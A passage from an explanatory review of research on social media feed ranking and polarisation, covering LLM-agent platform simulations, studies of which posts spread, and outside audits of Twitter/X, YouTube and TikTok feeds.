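The popularity model also leaves out who follows whom. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) includes this by simulating a small platform with 500 users, all played by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey, including age, income, religion and party. In each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random user, who could write a post about a news story, reshare a post or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. Posts that had been reshared often were more likely to appear among the five from strangers.

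Over five runs, the users sorted themselves into party camps, and about 92% of follows stayed within a camp. This corresponds to an average score of −0.84 on an index of separation, where −1 means that every follow stays within a camp. Attention was very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of reshares. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts (a correlation of 0.11).

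Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". Their basic platform doesn't show this, because half of each user's feed favoured popular posts. The better test is a version that filled that half with strangers' newest posts. The political camps stayed just as separate, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger, but the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. In this simulation, engagement ranking therefore accounted for much of the inequality in followers but not for the political separation.

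The chronological version was one of six remedies they tried.

| Remedy | Separation into camps | Inequality of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Not reduced | Fell sharply | Grew |
| Favour posts with few reshares | No measurable change | Fell somewhat | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
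| Favour posts showing empathy and reasoning | Fell modestly | Rose slightly | Fell substantially |
| Hide follower and reshare counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts approved of by people who usually disagree, or posts with qualities thought to ease division, such as empathy and reasoning. Favouring empathy and reasoning cut the share of follows within a camp only from about 92% to 87%, and it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Showing users more posts from the other party achieved little because they still engaged mainly with their own side.

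Larooij and Törnberg's explanation is that reshares both spread posts and introduce users to new accounts to follow, so partisan resharing shapes the network that determines what people see next. They regard their results as upper limits, since no company would adopt such drastic versions of the remedies. However, the four remedies that changed the ranking affected only the half of the feed that came from strangers, and a real platform could re-rank all of it.

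### Whether simulated users count as evidence

A language model told to play a Republican may behave like a stereotype of one, and follow other Republicans more faithfully than a real voter would. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the risk of built-in bias. They found the same broad patterns on the basic platform with two other language models, but models trained on similar text may share a stereotype. Their review of such simulations, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), finds that validation "remains poorly addressed" and that many studies test only whether the behaviour seems believable.

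Simulation results can also depend on details that ought not to matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Changing only the layout of a player's description, for instance from prose to a table, moved one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by 1. In a simulated social network, measures of polarisation changed with how the researchers arranged the initial links between users. Ye and colleagues want the most demanding checks for claims about which policies work, which would include claims based on a comparison of six remedies.

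*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It used 13,835 simulated users to compare three ways of getting people to engage with verified news. One of these, adding news posts to the feed, could be checked against a comparable study of real people, and the effects were in the same direction and of similar size for a given amount of added news. However, predicting responses to extra news is probably easier than predicting how a whole network will grow. The paper recommends using simulations only to decide what to test on people.

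### Predictions that real data could refute

If people's impulses and considered wishes conflict, some changes to a feed should lengthen visits but lower the ratings users later give them. If a platform surveyed its users after many feed changes and found that visit length and ratings always rose together, that would be good evidence against the model. Some heavy users should also quit abruptly when a feed becomes too hard to put down.

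The popularity model applies only where partisans react more often than moderates. Germano and colleagues cite data on 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the political extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political news, but not of the sport or entertainment news. Giving reactions more weight should therefore polarise the political news people read, but not the sports news. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest using Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky to test whether a weaker link between users' extremity and their activity leads to less amplification.

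Germano and colleagues also looked for effects of Facebook's 2018 formula, which they treat as a rise in η. In Italian surveys, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate range before the change. After it, people who used the internet to form political opinions became about 5 percentage points more likely than others to do so. Their affective polarisation rose by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, which is about 0.12 standard deviations, although the paper's text gives 0.9. In American surveys, Facebook users became 4 to 7 points more likely than users of other platforms to call themselves very liberal or very conservative.

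These results fit the prediction, but other causes could explain them. The Italian surveys didn't ask about Facebook, and Italy held a general election two months after the change, which may have affected internet users differently from other people. The Italian results did hold when the months around the vote were left out. The American surveys were too infrequent to show whether the two groups had been following parallel trends before the change.

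The same authors should write differently after a platform changes its ranking weights if ranking gives them an incentive to be divisive. If parties and news outlets kept their tone when angry reactions stopped counting, the incentive would be weaker than the theory implies.

Larooij and Törnberg's simulations predict that switching a real platform to a newest-first feed would spread attention more evenly, leave users following their own side as much as before, and give partisan accounts a larger advantage. Critics of engagement ranking would expect that advantage to shrink, and comparisons of real feeds can help show which prediction is right.

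## Studies of which posts spread

An engagement-ranked feed will favour attacks on the other party only if enough people react to them. To find out whether people do, researchers have collected large numbers of real posts and checked which kinds users reshared most. Most of these studies are observational, so divisive posts may be reshared for reasons unrelated to their divisiveness.

### Moral and emotional words

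Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used existing lists of moral words and emotional words, and focused on words that appear on both, such as "hate". Each moral-emotional word in a tweet went with about 20% more retweets, after they allowed for influences such as the tweeter's follower count. The increases multiply, so a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than an otherwise similar tweet with none.

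Moral-emotional language can be approving as well as hostile. Most tweets about same-sex marriage at the time were approving, and on that topic each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. On climate change, only negative words went with more retweets. For gun control and climate change, the increase in retweets was larger among users on the author's own political side than among those on the other.

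Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets and found the effect in only two. In one of those, on Covid-19, the effect disappeared once they controlled for the same factors as the original study. They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. A higher count of these letters predicted more retweets in four of the six collections, and the count was a better predictor than moral-emotional words alone in five. With so many tweets, a feature that is only correlated with a tweet's length, topic or author can appear to cause retweets.

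Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) re-examined the question in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, using 849,266 messages and a preregistered analysis plan. The topics included the appointment of Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court and the death of George Floyd, according to Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter*. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, the estimate fell to 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. At that rate, three such words would add about 40% more shares, compared with 73% under the earlier study's estimate.

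Word lists are a crude way to detect moral language because they ignore context. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, had a language model judge the moral content of tweets in nine of the earlier collections. They found a significant link with retweets in seven, and in six of those, moral content was associated with roughly two to four times as many retweets. These ratios seem to be for whole tweets rather than individual words, so they shouldn't be compared with the 12%. The model matched human judgements 72% of the time, only slightly more often than the word lists, which matched 68% to 70% of the time.

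Correlation alone does not show that moral-emotional wording causes people to share posts. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) tested this in five experiments with 2,498 people. Adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them, and strong partisans were especially likely to share such messages. The researchers chose what participants saw, so a platform's ranking could not have produced the result. However, they measured only what people intended to share, and people may be more or less careful on a real platform.

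The effect may also vary with the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals for a problem, but that the effect weakened or reversed when the issue was how institutions were run.

### Posts about the other party

Moral words are only loosely connected with political division. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) looked for a closer connection in 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to each political side, including politicians' names and terms such as "leftist" or "right-wing". For a Republican senator, "Biden" is an out-group word and "Trump" an in-group word.

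Across eight sets of posts, each additional out-group word was associated with an average of 67% more shares, each negative word with 14% more, and each moral-emotional word with 10% more. In-group words had no reliable effect. The table shows the change in shares for each additional word.

| Accounts | Platform | Out-group word | In-group word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | Twitter | +46% | +10% |
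| Liberal news outlets | Facebook | +57% | 0% |
| Conservative news outlets | Twitter | +29% | +23% |
| Conservative news outlets | Facebook | +35% | +37% |
| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | +113% | −25% |
| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | +58% | +2% |
| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | +180% | −15% |
| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | +65% | +20% |

Rathje and colleagues describe the average as a 67% increase in the odds of a share. Their models predict the logarithm of the number of shares, so, more accurately, each out-group word multiplies the expected number by about 1.67. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get about 167 with one out-group word and 279 with two. The advantage was much larger for politicians than for news outlets, and conservative outlets on Facebook did slightly better with in-group words.

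On Facebook, readers could also respond with emoji. Each out-group word more than doubled the number of "angry" reactions on average, and in posts by liberal news outlets it more than tripled them. Out-group words also drew many more laughing reactions, which suggests mockery. In-group words were associated with 57% more "love" reactions.

Counting mentions of the other party can't separate hostility from news about opponents. One of the most popular posts from a liberal outlet simply announced that President Trump had been impeached, and people may have shared it because it was major news. But Trump's fame does not explain the whole pattern, because general labels such as "leftist" went with an even larger increase of 91%.

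Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, used a language model to identify hostility in 62,118 Facebook posts from American politicians, commentators and news outlets in July 2024. At the start of the month, hostile posts by conservative accounts got 43% more engagement than other posts by conservative accounts, and posts expressing solidarity with their own side got 36% more. For liberal accounts, the figures were 47% and 20%.

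The order changed when a party was in trouble, with solidarity gaining more engagement than hostility. After a gunman shot Donald Trump on 13 July, solidarity gained conservative accounts 53% more engagement and hostility only 20% more. After Joe Biden gave up his campaign for re-election on 21 July, solidarity gained liberal accounts 91% more and hostility 79% more. Marks and colleagues point to a similar change in Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022, documented in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues, 2024). Hostility usually attracts engagement in American politics, but how much it attracts depends on events.

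### Seven platforms compared

These results could all reflect the habits of one or two platforms. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, compared 10,966,502 posts with links to news sites on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, most of them from January 2024. They used the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics to rate the sites for quality, on a scale with Infowars at the bottom and the BBC and Reuters at the top.

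Mosleh and colleagues compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, because people who link to Infowars may have more followers, or more excitable ones, than people who link to Reuters. On every platform, a user's links to low-quality news sites drew more likes and reshares than their links to high-quality ones. Across all the platforms combined, links to the worst sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the best.

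Good news sites still received far more engagement in total because users linked to them far more often. Bad sites' lead in engagement per link seems to come more from the weak performance of a few famous good sites, such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, than from the appeal of bad ones. Paywalls do not explain this lead, which remained when the researchers accounted for them.

Conservative news did better on platforms where most of the news was conservative, and liberal news did better where most of it was liberal. Neither side had a significant advantage on average across the seven platforms. Earlier studies of Twitter and Facebook had suggested a general advantage for the right, but these results suggest that it depends more on who uses a platform.

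Low quality and divisiveness often go together, but they are not the same. *Misinformation thrives on outrage, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which sources of misinformation consistently provoked more outrage than credible news did. The comparison also leaves out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where the researchers could not collect individual users' posts, so it provides no direct evidence about the largest feeds.

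### How reshares carry a post away from its author

Suppose Ana posts an angry story about a local politician. Many of her followers know her and can judge how seriously to take it. Ben, one of those followers, reshares the story, and Carla, who follows Ben, reshares it from him. Carla's followers may never have heard of Ana. They have only the text and the fact that Carla shared it, and they may not see any corrections Ana's friends posted in the replies.

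Researchers call the resulting tree of reshares a cascade. Its depth is the number of reshares from the original post to the most distant copy, so the cascade from Ana through Ben to Carla has a depth of two.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 retweet cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, all of stories that fact-checkers had investigated. True stories never went deeper than ten retweets, while the deepest false ones went beyond 19. False political stories went deeper than any other kind. True stories took about 20 times as long as false ones to reach a depth of ten and six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them.

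Replies to the false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to the true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false stories were more novel, compared with what users had seen in the previous 60 days. Novelty and disgust could help a false story spread even without a ranking algorithm. Most of the study period also came before Twitter introduced its ranked feed, so engagement ranking is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The sample may also exaggerate the difference, because fact-checkers do not choose true stories at random. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) followed chains of replies to fact-checked content in Chile and found that false content reached 3,000 users in two hours, while true content took six.

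Hateful posts show a similar pattern. In *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) compared 991 hateful tweets with 24,228 ordinary ones. The average hateful cascade contained about 22 posts and lasted 310 hours, against fewer than 3 posts and 48 hours for the others. At least half of the tweets in the collection got no retweets, so a few very successful tweets account for much of these averages. The author's standing also mattered. Among accounts that Twitter had verified as being of public interest, cascades from hateful tweets were 3.5 times as large as those from ordinary tweets.

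Depth is partly guesswork in studies like these, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet, even if the user found it through someone else's retweet. Maarouf and colleagues had to infer the path from retweet times and who followed whom. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), reconstructing paths this way significantly changed which users looked influential. Nobody has a record of the real paths to check the reconstructions against.

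A long chain of reshares may also reveal less about a story than it seems to. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, matched true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, and the difference in the shape of their spread disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the pattern of their reshares (Stanford News, 2021). False stories seem to spread through longer chains mainly because each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on.

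A small difference of this kind compounds at every step. Suppose each copy of a calm story is reshared 0.8 times on average, and each copy of an angry one 0.9 times. At the tenth step, the angry story averages about 0.35 reshares (0.9¹⁰), more than three times the calm story's 0.11 (0.8¹⁰). Over all steps, including the original post, the angry story averages 10 posts and the calm one 5.

### Limits on forwarding

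By the same arithmetic, a limit on resharing could reduce the spread of provocative posts without anyone having to judge their content. If a platform stopped every chain after five reshares, the angry story's total would fall from 10 posts to about 4.7, and the calm story's from 5 to about 3.7. Facebook's data scientists made a related proposal to stop favouring deep reshares.

WhatsApp, a private messaging service owned by Facebook's parent company, tightened its limit on forwarding in April 2020, when false claims about Covid-19 were circulating. Users could previously forward any message to up to five chats at once. The new rule reduced this to one chat for messages that had passed through a chain of five or more forwards. Later that month WhatsApp reported that the number of these messages had fallen by 70%.

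The company made this measurement itself, and outsiders could not repeat it because WhatsApp encrypts its messages. There was no comparison group of users without the limit, but the limit probably caused most of the fall, which was large and came soon after the change. The figure covers harmless jokes and useful advice as well as rumours, and it does not show whether people became less misinformed or less hostile. WhatsApp chats have no engagement-ranked feed, so the episode shows that messages can spread through long chains of people without one.

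### What people choose and what ranking shows them

The number of shares a post gets is the number of people who see it multiplied by the fraction of them who share it. Most of these studies recorded only the shares. Suppose 2% of viewers share an ordinary post and 2.4% share an attack on the other party, so each viewer is 20% more likely to share the attack. If the platform responds to early reactions by showing the attack to 40% more people, it gets 68% more shares. Rathje and colleagues found almost the same increase, 67%, for each out-group word, but a 67% difference in people's willingness to share would produce that increase without any effect from ranking.

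Facebook gave extra weight to angry reactions for much of the period that Rathje and colleagues studied, which would have given posts about the other party extra reach. But hostile posts still got over 40% more engagement in the first days of July 2024, years after Facebook had cut that weight to zero. The weight on anger therefore can't have been the only cause, although the formula may have continued to favour hostile posts through comments and reshares.

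The two influences are easier to separate on Mastodon, because it shows posts in chronological order. Mosleh and colleagues found that the advantage of low-quality links was particularly strong there. On X, the only platform in their study with data on views, users' low-quality links got more views, but the association between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as that between quality and engagement. Extra views therefore can't account for all the extra engagement. Engagement also probably caused some of the views, since X shows people more of what others react to.

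Together with the experiments on moral-emotional wording, this is good evidence that people have some preference of their own for sharing provocative or unreliable material. The evidence is more direct for moral-emotional language and low-quality news than for attacks on the other party, because the main studies of those attacks were done on Facebook and Twitter when both ranked their feeds.

The preference is also that of people who share posts, who may not be typical users. Rathje and colleagues could not tell whose engagement they had counted. If strong partisans do much of the sharing, as the popularity model assumes, a post can spread widely even though most of its readers dislike it. Rathje and Van Bavel note in *Psychology of virality* that widely shared content is often not widely liked, and that similar content tends to spread offline.

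Sharing a post does not always show considered support for it, either. Dolan (2025), in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, reports on a study of more than a million posts linking to Change.org petitions. Outrage helped the posts spread but did not always lead people to sign.

Share counts alone can't show how much the ranking algorithm contributes to the spread of provocative posts. Such posts have an advantage even where no such algorithm operates, but a ranked feed may turn a modest human preference into a much larger difference in what everyone sees. To measure the algorithm's effect, researchers have to compare the ranked feed with a baseline or change feeds directly, as experimenters have done by removing reshares and hiding toxic posts.

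## Audits of what ranked feeds show

In an outside audit, researchers who do not work for the platform record the posts that its feed delivers, not just the ones that people share. They compare a user's ranked feed with the same user's chronological feed, collect feeds that volunteers donate, or run automated accounts and log what the platform recommends.

### What each method can see

On a platform that offers both a ranked feed and a chronological feed of followed accounts, researchers can collect the two for the same person at the same moment. The person's politics, interests and followed accounts are then the same for both feeds, so any consistent difference comes from the ranking. That difference includes the effects of both adding strangers' posts and reordering posts from followed accounts. One weakness of the method is that the ranking has already influenced whom the person follows,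 and therefore what appears in the chronological feed. The method is also of little use on TikTok, where the main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations.

Volunteers usually donate their feeds by installing a browser extension that records the posts they see. These records show what the platform serves to real people with years of history on it, and often what they react to. But people who agree to this may be unusual, and a browser extension records nothing from a phone app. Donated feeds also need a baseline, because someone whose feed is full of political attacks may follow the accounts that post them. Milli and colleagues cite a crowdsourced audit of Twitter by Bouchaud and colleagues that used the chronological feed as a baseline and found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed.

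Automated accounts, often called sock puppets, are programs that pose as users. Researchers can make two of them identical except for the videos they watch, which is impossible with two people. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes an audit of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each program opened a random video in the national news section, let autoplay choose the next four, and logged up to 20 recommendations beside each video. The accounts had no viewing history, so the audit covers what YouTube shows new viewers, not regular ones.

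Researchers who audit a feed with invented users have to guess how real people behave, and that guess can determine the result. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos did not get noticeably political feeds, so the researchers had them search for political content as well. If they had tested only watching, they might have concluded that TikTok does not personalise political content.

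### Twitter's own comparison group

The 2022 paper *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* reports the largest measurement of this kind. A team of Twitter staff and academics led by Ferenc Huszár compared how far tweets by elected politicians in seven countries reached in the platform's ranked and chronological feeds during 2020. For the chronological feed, they used the 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on it, a group with nearly two million daily users.

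Huszár and colleagues reported amplification as a percentage above the baseline, so 100% means a party's tweets reached twice as far in the ranked feed. In Canada the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The mainstream right had the larger figure in six of the seven countries, all except Germany. People with the ranked feed spend longer on Twitter, which could raise every party's figure but does not readily explain the gap between parties.

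The team found no evidence that the ranking amplified the far left or far right more than moderate parties, which counts against the idea that engagement ranking always rewards extremes. The team could not explain why the ranking amplified the right more than the left. Amplification also varied widely among politicians in the same party, so the averages do not show how much the ranking amplified any one of them.

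These results predate Musk's purchase of the company, but a later experiment is consistent with them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's ranked feed in 2023 promoted conservative content and demoted traditional media. Measures of whose tweets spread furthest do not show whether those tweets are hostile, because a party could also gain reach with harmless posts.

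### Two feeds for the same person

In a 2025 journal article, Milli and colleagues examined the tone of tweets. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed.

Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, judged whether it expressed out-group hostility, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each political side.

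The table gives the average difference between a person's ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
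| Out-group hostility | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking amplified anger more than any other emotion. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a platform wants its users to come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

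The participants judged the tweets and may have read hostility into those they disliked, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, answer the questions about the tweets' content. The results were similar. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and the significant results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The study is the most direct evidence that Twitter's ranking increased the share of hostile posts beyond what resulted from users' choices of whom to follow.

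The last two rows give reason to doubt that engagement shows what people want. Users liked the ranked feed slightly more overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in their chronological feed. People also spend longer on Twitter with the ranked feed. Together, these findings fit the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, although the longer visits could equally be due to the non-political tweets.

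The study has some limitations. Its participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is tiring and unlike ordinary scrolling. The study also covered only about two weeks in February 2023, before Twitter revised its ranking weights and well before X replaced the system.

### What a feed based on stated preferences would contain

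Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want it. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one, and its tweets were less partisan and hostile. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

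A Democrat's twenty tweets might include one insulting Democrats and another insulting Republicans. If she rejects the first and welcomes the second, the total hostility in her feed falls, but the hostility she might adopt does not. Her feelings about Republicans may therefore be no warmer than before. Consistent with this, the study found no significant difference between the two feeds in how the tweets made people feel about either side.

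The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. This requires a person or a model to classify tweets as hostile or not, so the platform would no longer be following users' wishes alone.

The pool was also small, at twenty posts, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. Readers might welcome courteous arguments from the other party, but the pool may have contained few. A platform choosing from thousands of posts could get a different result.

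### Amplified posts and users' own values

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X users' feeds with what they say they value in life. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed an extension that collected their ranked For You feed and their feed of followed accounts. The researchers then scored the posts for the same values.

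Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values, while the posts that X amplified tended to clash with them. In an article republished by Stuff, members of the team say the ranking was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for people, concern for those far away, being dependable and protecting nature.

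To explain the clash, the researchers looked at how people reacted to posts. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched the user's values, while replies often went to posts that clashed with them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but in their own account the researchers claim this only about replies.

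Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, so they could dominate the ranking only if X weighted them heavily. The researchers inferred that it did, and the weights published in 2023 make this plausible. Twitter's revised formula counted a predicted reply as 27 likes. If 6.8% of reactions are replies and the rest are likes, replies contribute about two-thirds of the total score (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93 for the likes). This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study was observational and X may have changed the weights by the autumn of 2024.

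The clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In Stuff, the researchers attribute this to Democrats' tendency to reply to posts they object to more strongly, which would train the model to show them more such posts. Epstein was less certain when he spoke to 404 Media. He said X may simply have more right-wing content, or Democrats may engage more often with posts they disagree with.

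The pattern could also arise without a personal feedback loop. If X amplifies posts about tradition and rules in everyone's feed, and Democrats care less about those values on average, their feeds will clash more with their values even if they never reply to posts. Comparing Democrats who often reply with Democrats who rarely do would help to distinguish these explanations, as long as the two groups had similar values and followed similar accounts.

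A clash of values is also different from hostility. A polite post praising obedience would count as a clash for a user who puts little value on obedience, and a vicious post about a cause the user cares about might count as a match. The headline word "ragebait" is therefore stronger than the main measurement supports.

### X's reply, and how to check it

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the diagnosis. In an August 2026 post quoted by 404 Media, he wrote, "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor." He said that X had fixed the problem the month before by giving more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by roughly 90%.

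The boost is in the public code, though it is smaller than Bier said. According to Mick, a predicted reply between users who follow each other was still worth 20 points in early December. Bier also said that X no longer favoured replies in the way the study described. The weights published that August still favoured ordinary replies over likes, though less than in 2023.

Boosting friends' posts pushes other posts down. Someone who follows only politicians and news outlets, none of whom follow back, has no friends' posts to boost, so the change would not reorder their feed. For the average to fall by 90%, friends' posts must have displaced a great deal of ragebait in other people's feeds, which is possible but can't be confirmed from the code alone.

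To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how X defined ragebait and how often users saw it before and after the change. A comparison with users who did not get the boost would be better still, because the news changes from month to month and X also adjusts other parts of the ranking. In mid-July, for example, it began favouring people's replies in their friends' comment sections (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). X may well have such a comparison, since it runs experiments on its feed.

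Researchers could have tested the claim without X's help by collecting donated feeds through June and July and classifying the posts themselves. Epstein's data ended in October 2024, too early to test it. The outside reviewers Musk promised could confirm that the boost is running, but not how much ragebait it removed.

### YouTube and the missing rabbit hole

The fear that recommendations radicalise people first centred on YouTube. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) attributes much of the interest in audits to a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, who traced possible recommendation paths from milder channels to those of the alt-right, a far-right movement. Such paths show that viewers could follow them, but don't show that many viewers do.

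Later research mostly failed to find the "rabbit hole". According to a summary by Milli and colleagues, people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so they may already have been looking for such material. An audit of YouTube's short videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election found that recommendations quickly moved away from politics, usually towards entertainment.

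In one of the more convincing audits, published in 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues had automated accounts replay the YouTube viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then continued with what the person watched next, and others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than people's own choices, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos.

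These null results concern the typical direction of recommendations, so they do not rule out harm to a small group of viewers. They also do not show that YouTube's earlier system was harmless, because the company changed its recommendations in 2019 to show less borderline material. The recommendations may still be unbalanced, since YouTube can keep recommending videos from one side without moving a viewer towards more extreme ones.

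### TikTok in two election cycles

The largest recent audit of TikTok found a difference between the parties in what the app recommended. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report 323 experiments with automated accounts in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the method. Each week the team created 21 accounts, placed in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then up to 1,200 videos that TikTok recommended. A few went straight to the recommended videos.

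According to PsyPost, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than the Democratic accounts did, while the Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more from the other side. Videos attacking a party accounted for most of the difference. The difference appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers controlled for likes, views, shares, comments and follower counts.

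Those public counts don't include watch time, which TikTok reportedly predicts when it ranks videos. If people watched Republican videos for longer, a model with no information about parties could produce the same skew. The researchers also judged political content from transcripts, which they had for only about a quarter of recommended videos. A check suggested that the rest had a similar partisan mix.

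Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested whether feeds grow more one-sided over time. They ran 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States, most of them in September 2025 and four in January 2026. They used a language model to check each video's description and transcript for a match with the account's assigned interest. If the video matched, the account played it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account skipped it after a second or two.

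Each account in the main group first watched videos on one contentious topic, then spent about an hour a day on the recommended feed for 15 days. The accounts also watched any cooking videos that appeared, to give TikTok a neutral alternative. There were eight accounts for each topic.

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
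| Vaccines | 126 | Cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then cooking took over after about 5 days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Settled at a large, stable share |

Videos on topics prone to misinformation dwindled, whereas a rabbit hole would have made them more common. Political videos did not dwindle, and each political account got mainly videos from the side it had started with. The balance between the sides did not shift over the 15 days, so the political feeds were like echo chambers from the start but did not become more so. The measure records which side a video supports but not how extreme it is, so it would not have detected a move from mild to furious videos on the same side.

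The four accounts from January 2026 watched left- and right-leaning political videos without preferring either. TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning videos, and their feeds moved further left, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). If the scale is the difference between the two sides' shares, the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90%.

This seems to contradict the Republican skew of 2024. However, four accounts are weak evidence, and they liked and bookmarked videos, whereas the 2024 accounts only watched them. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may have affected which videos were popular. TikTok's ranking may instead favour attacks on whichever party holds the presidency, which was the Democrats in 2024 and the Republicans in 2026. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it. Testing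 it would take audits across several changes of government.

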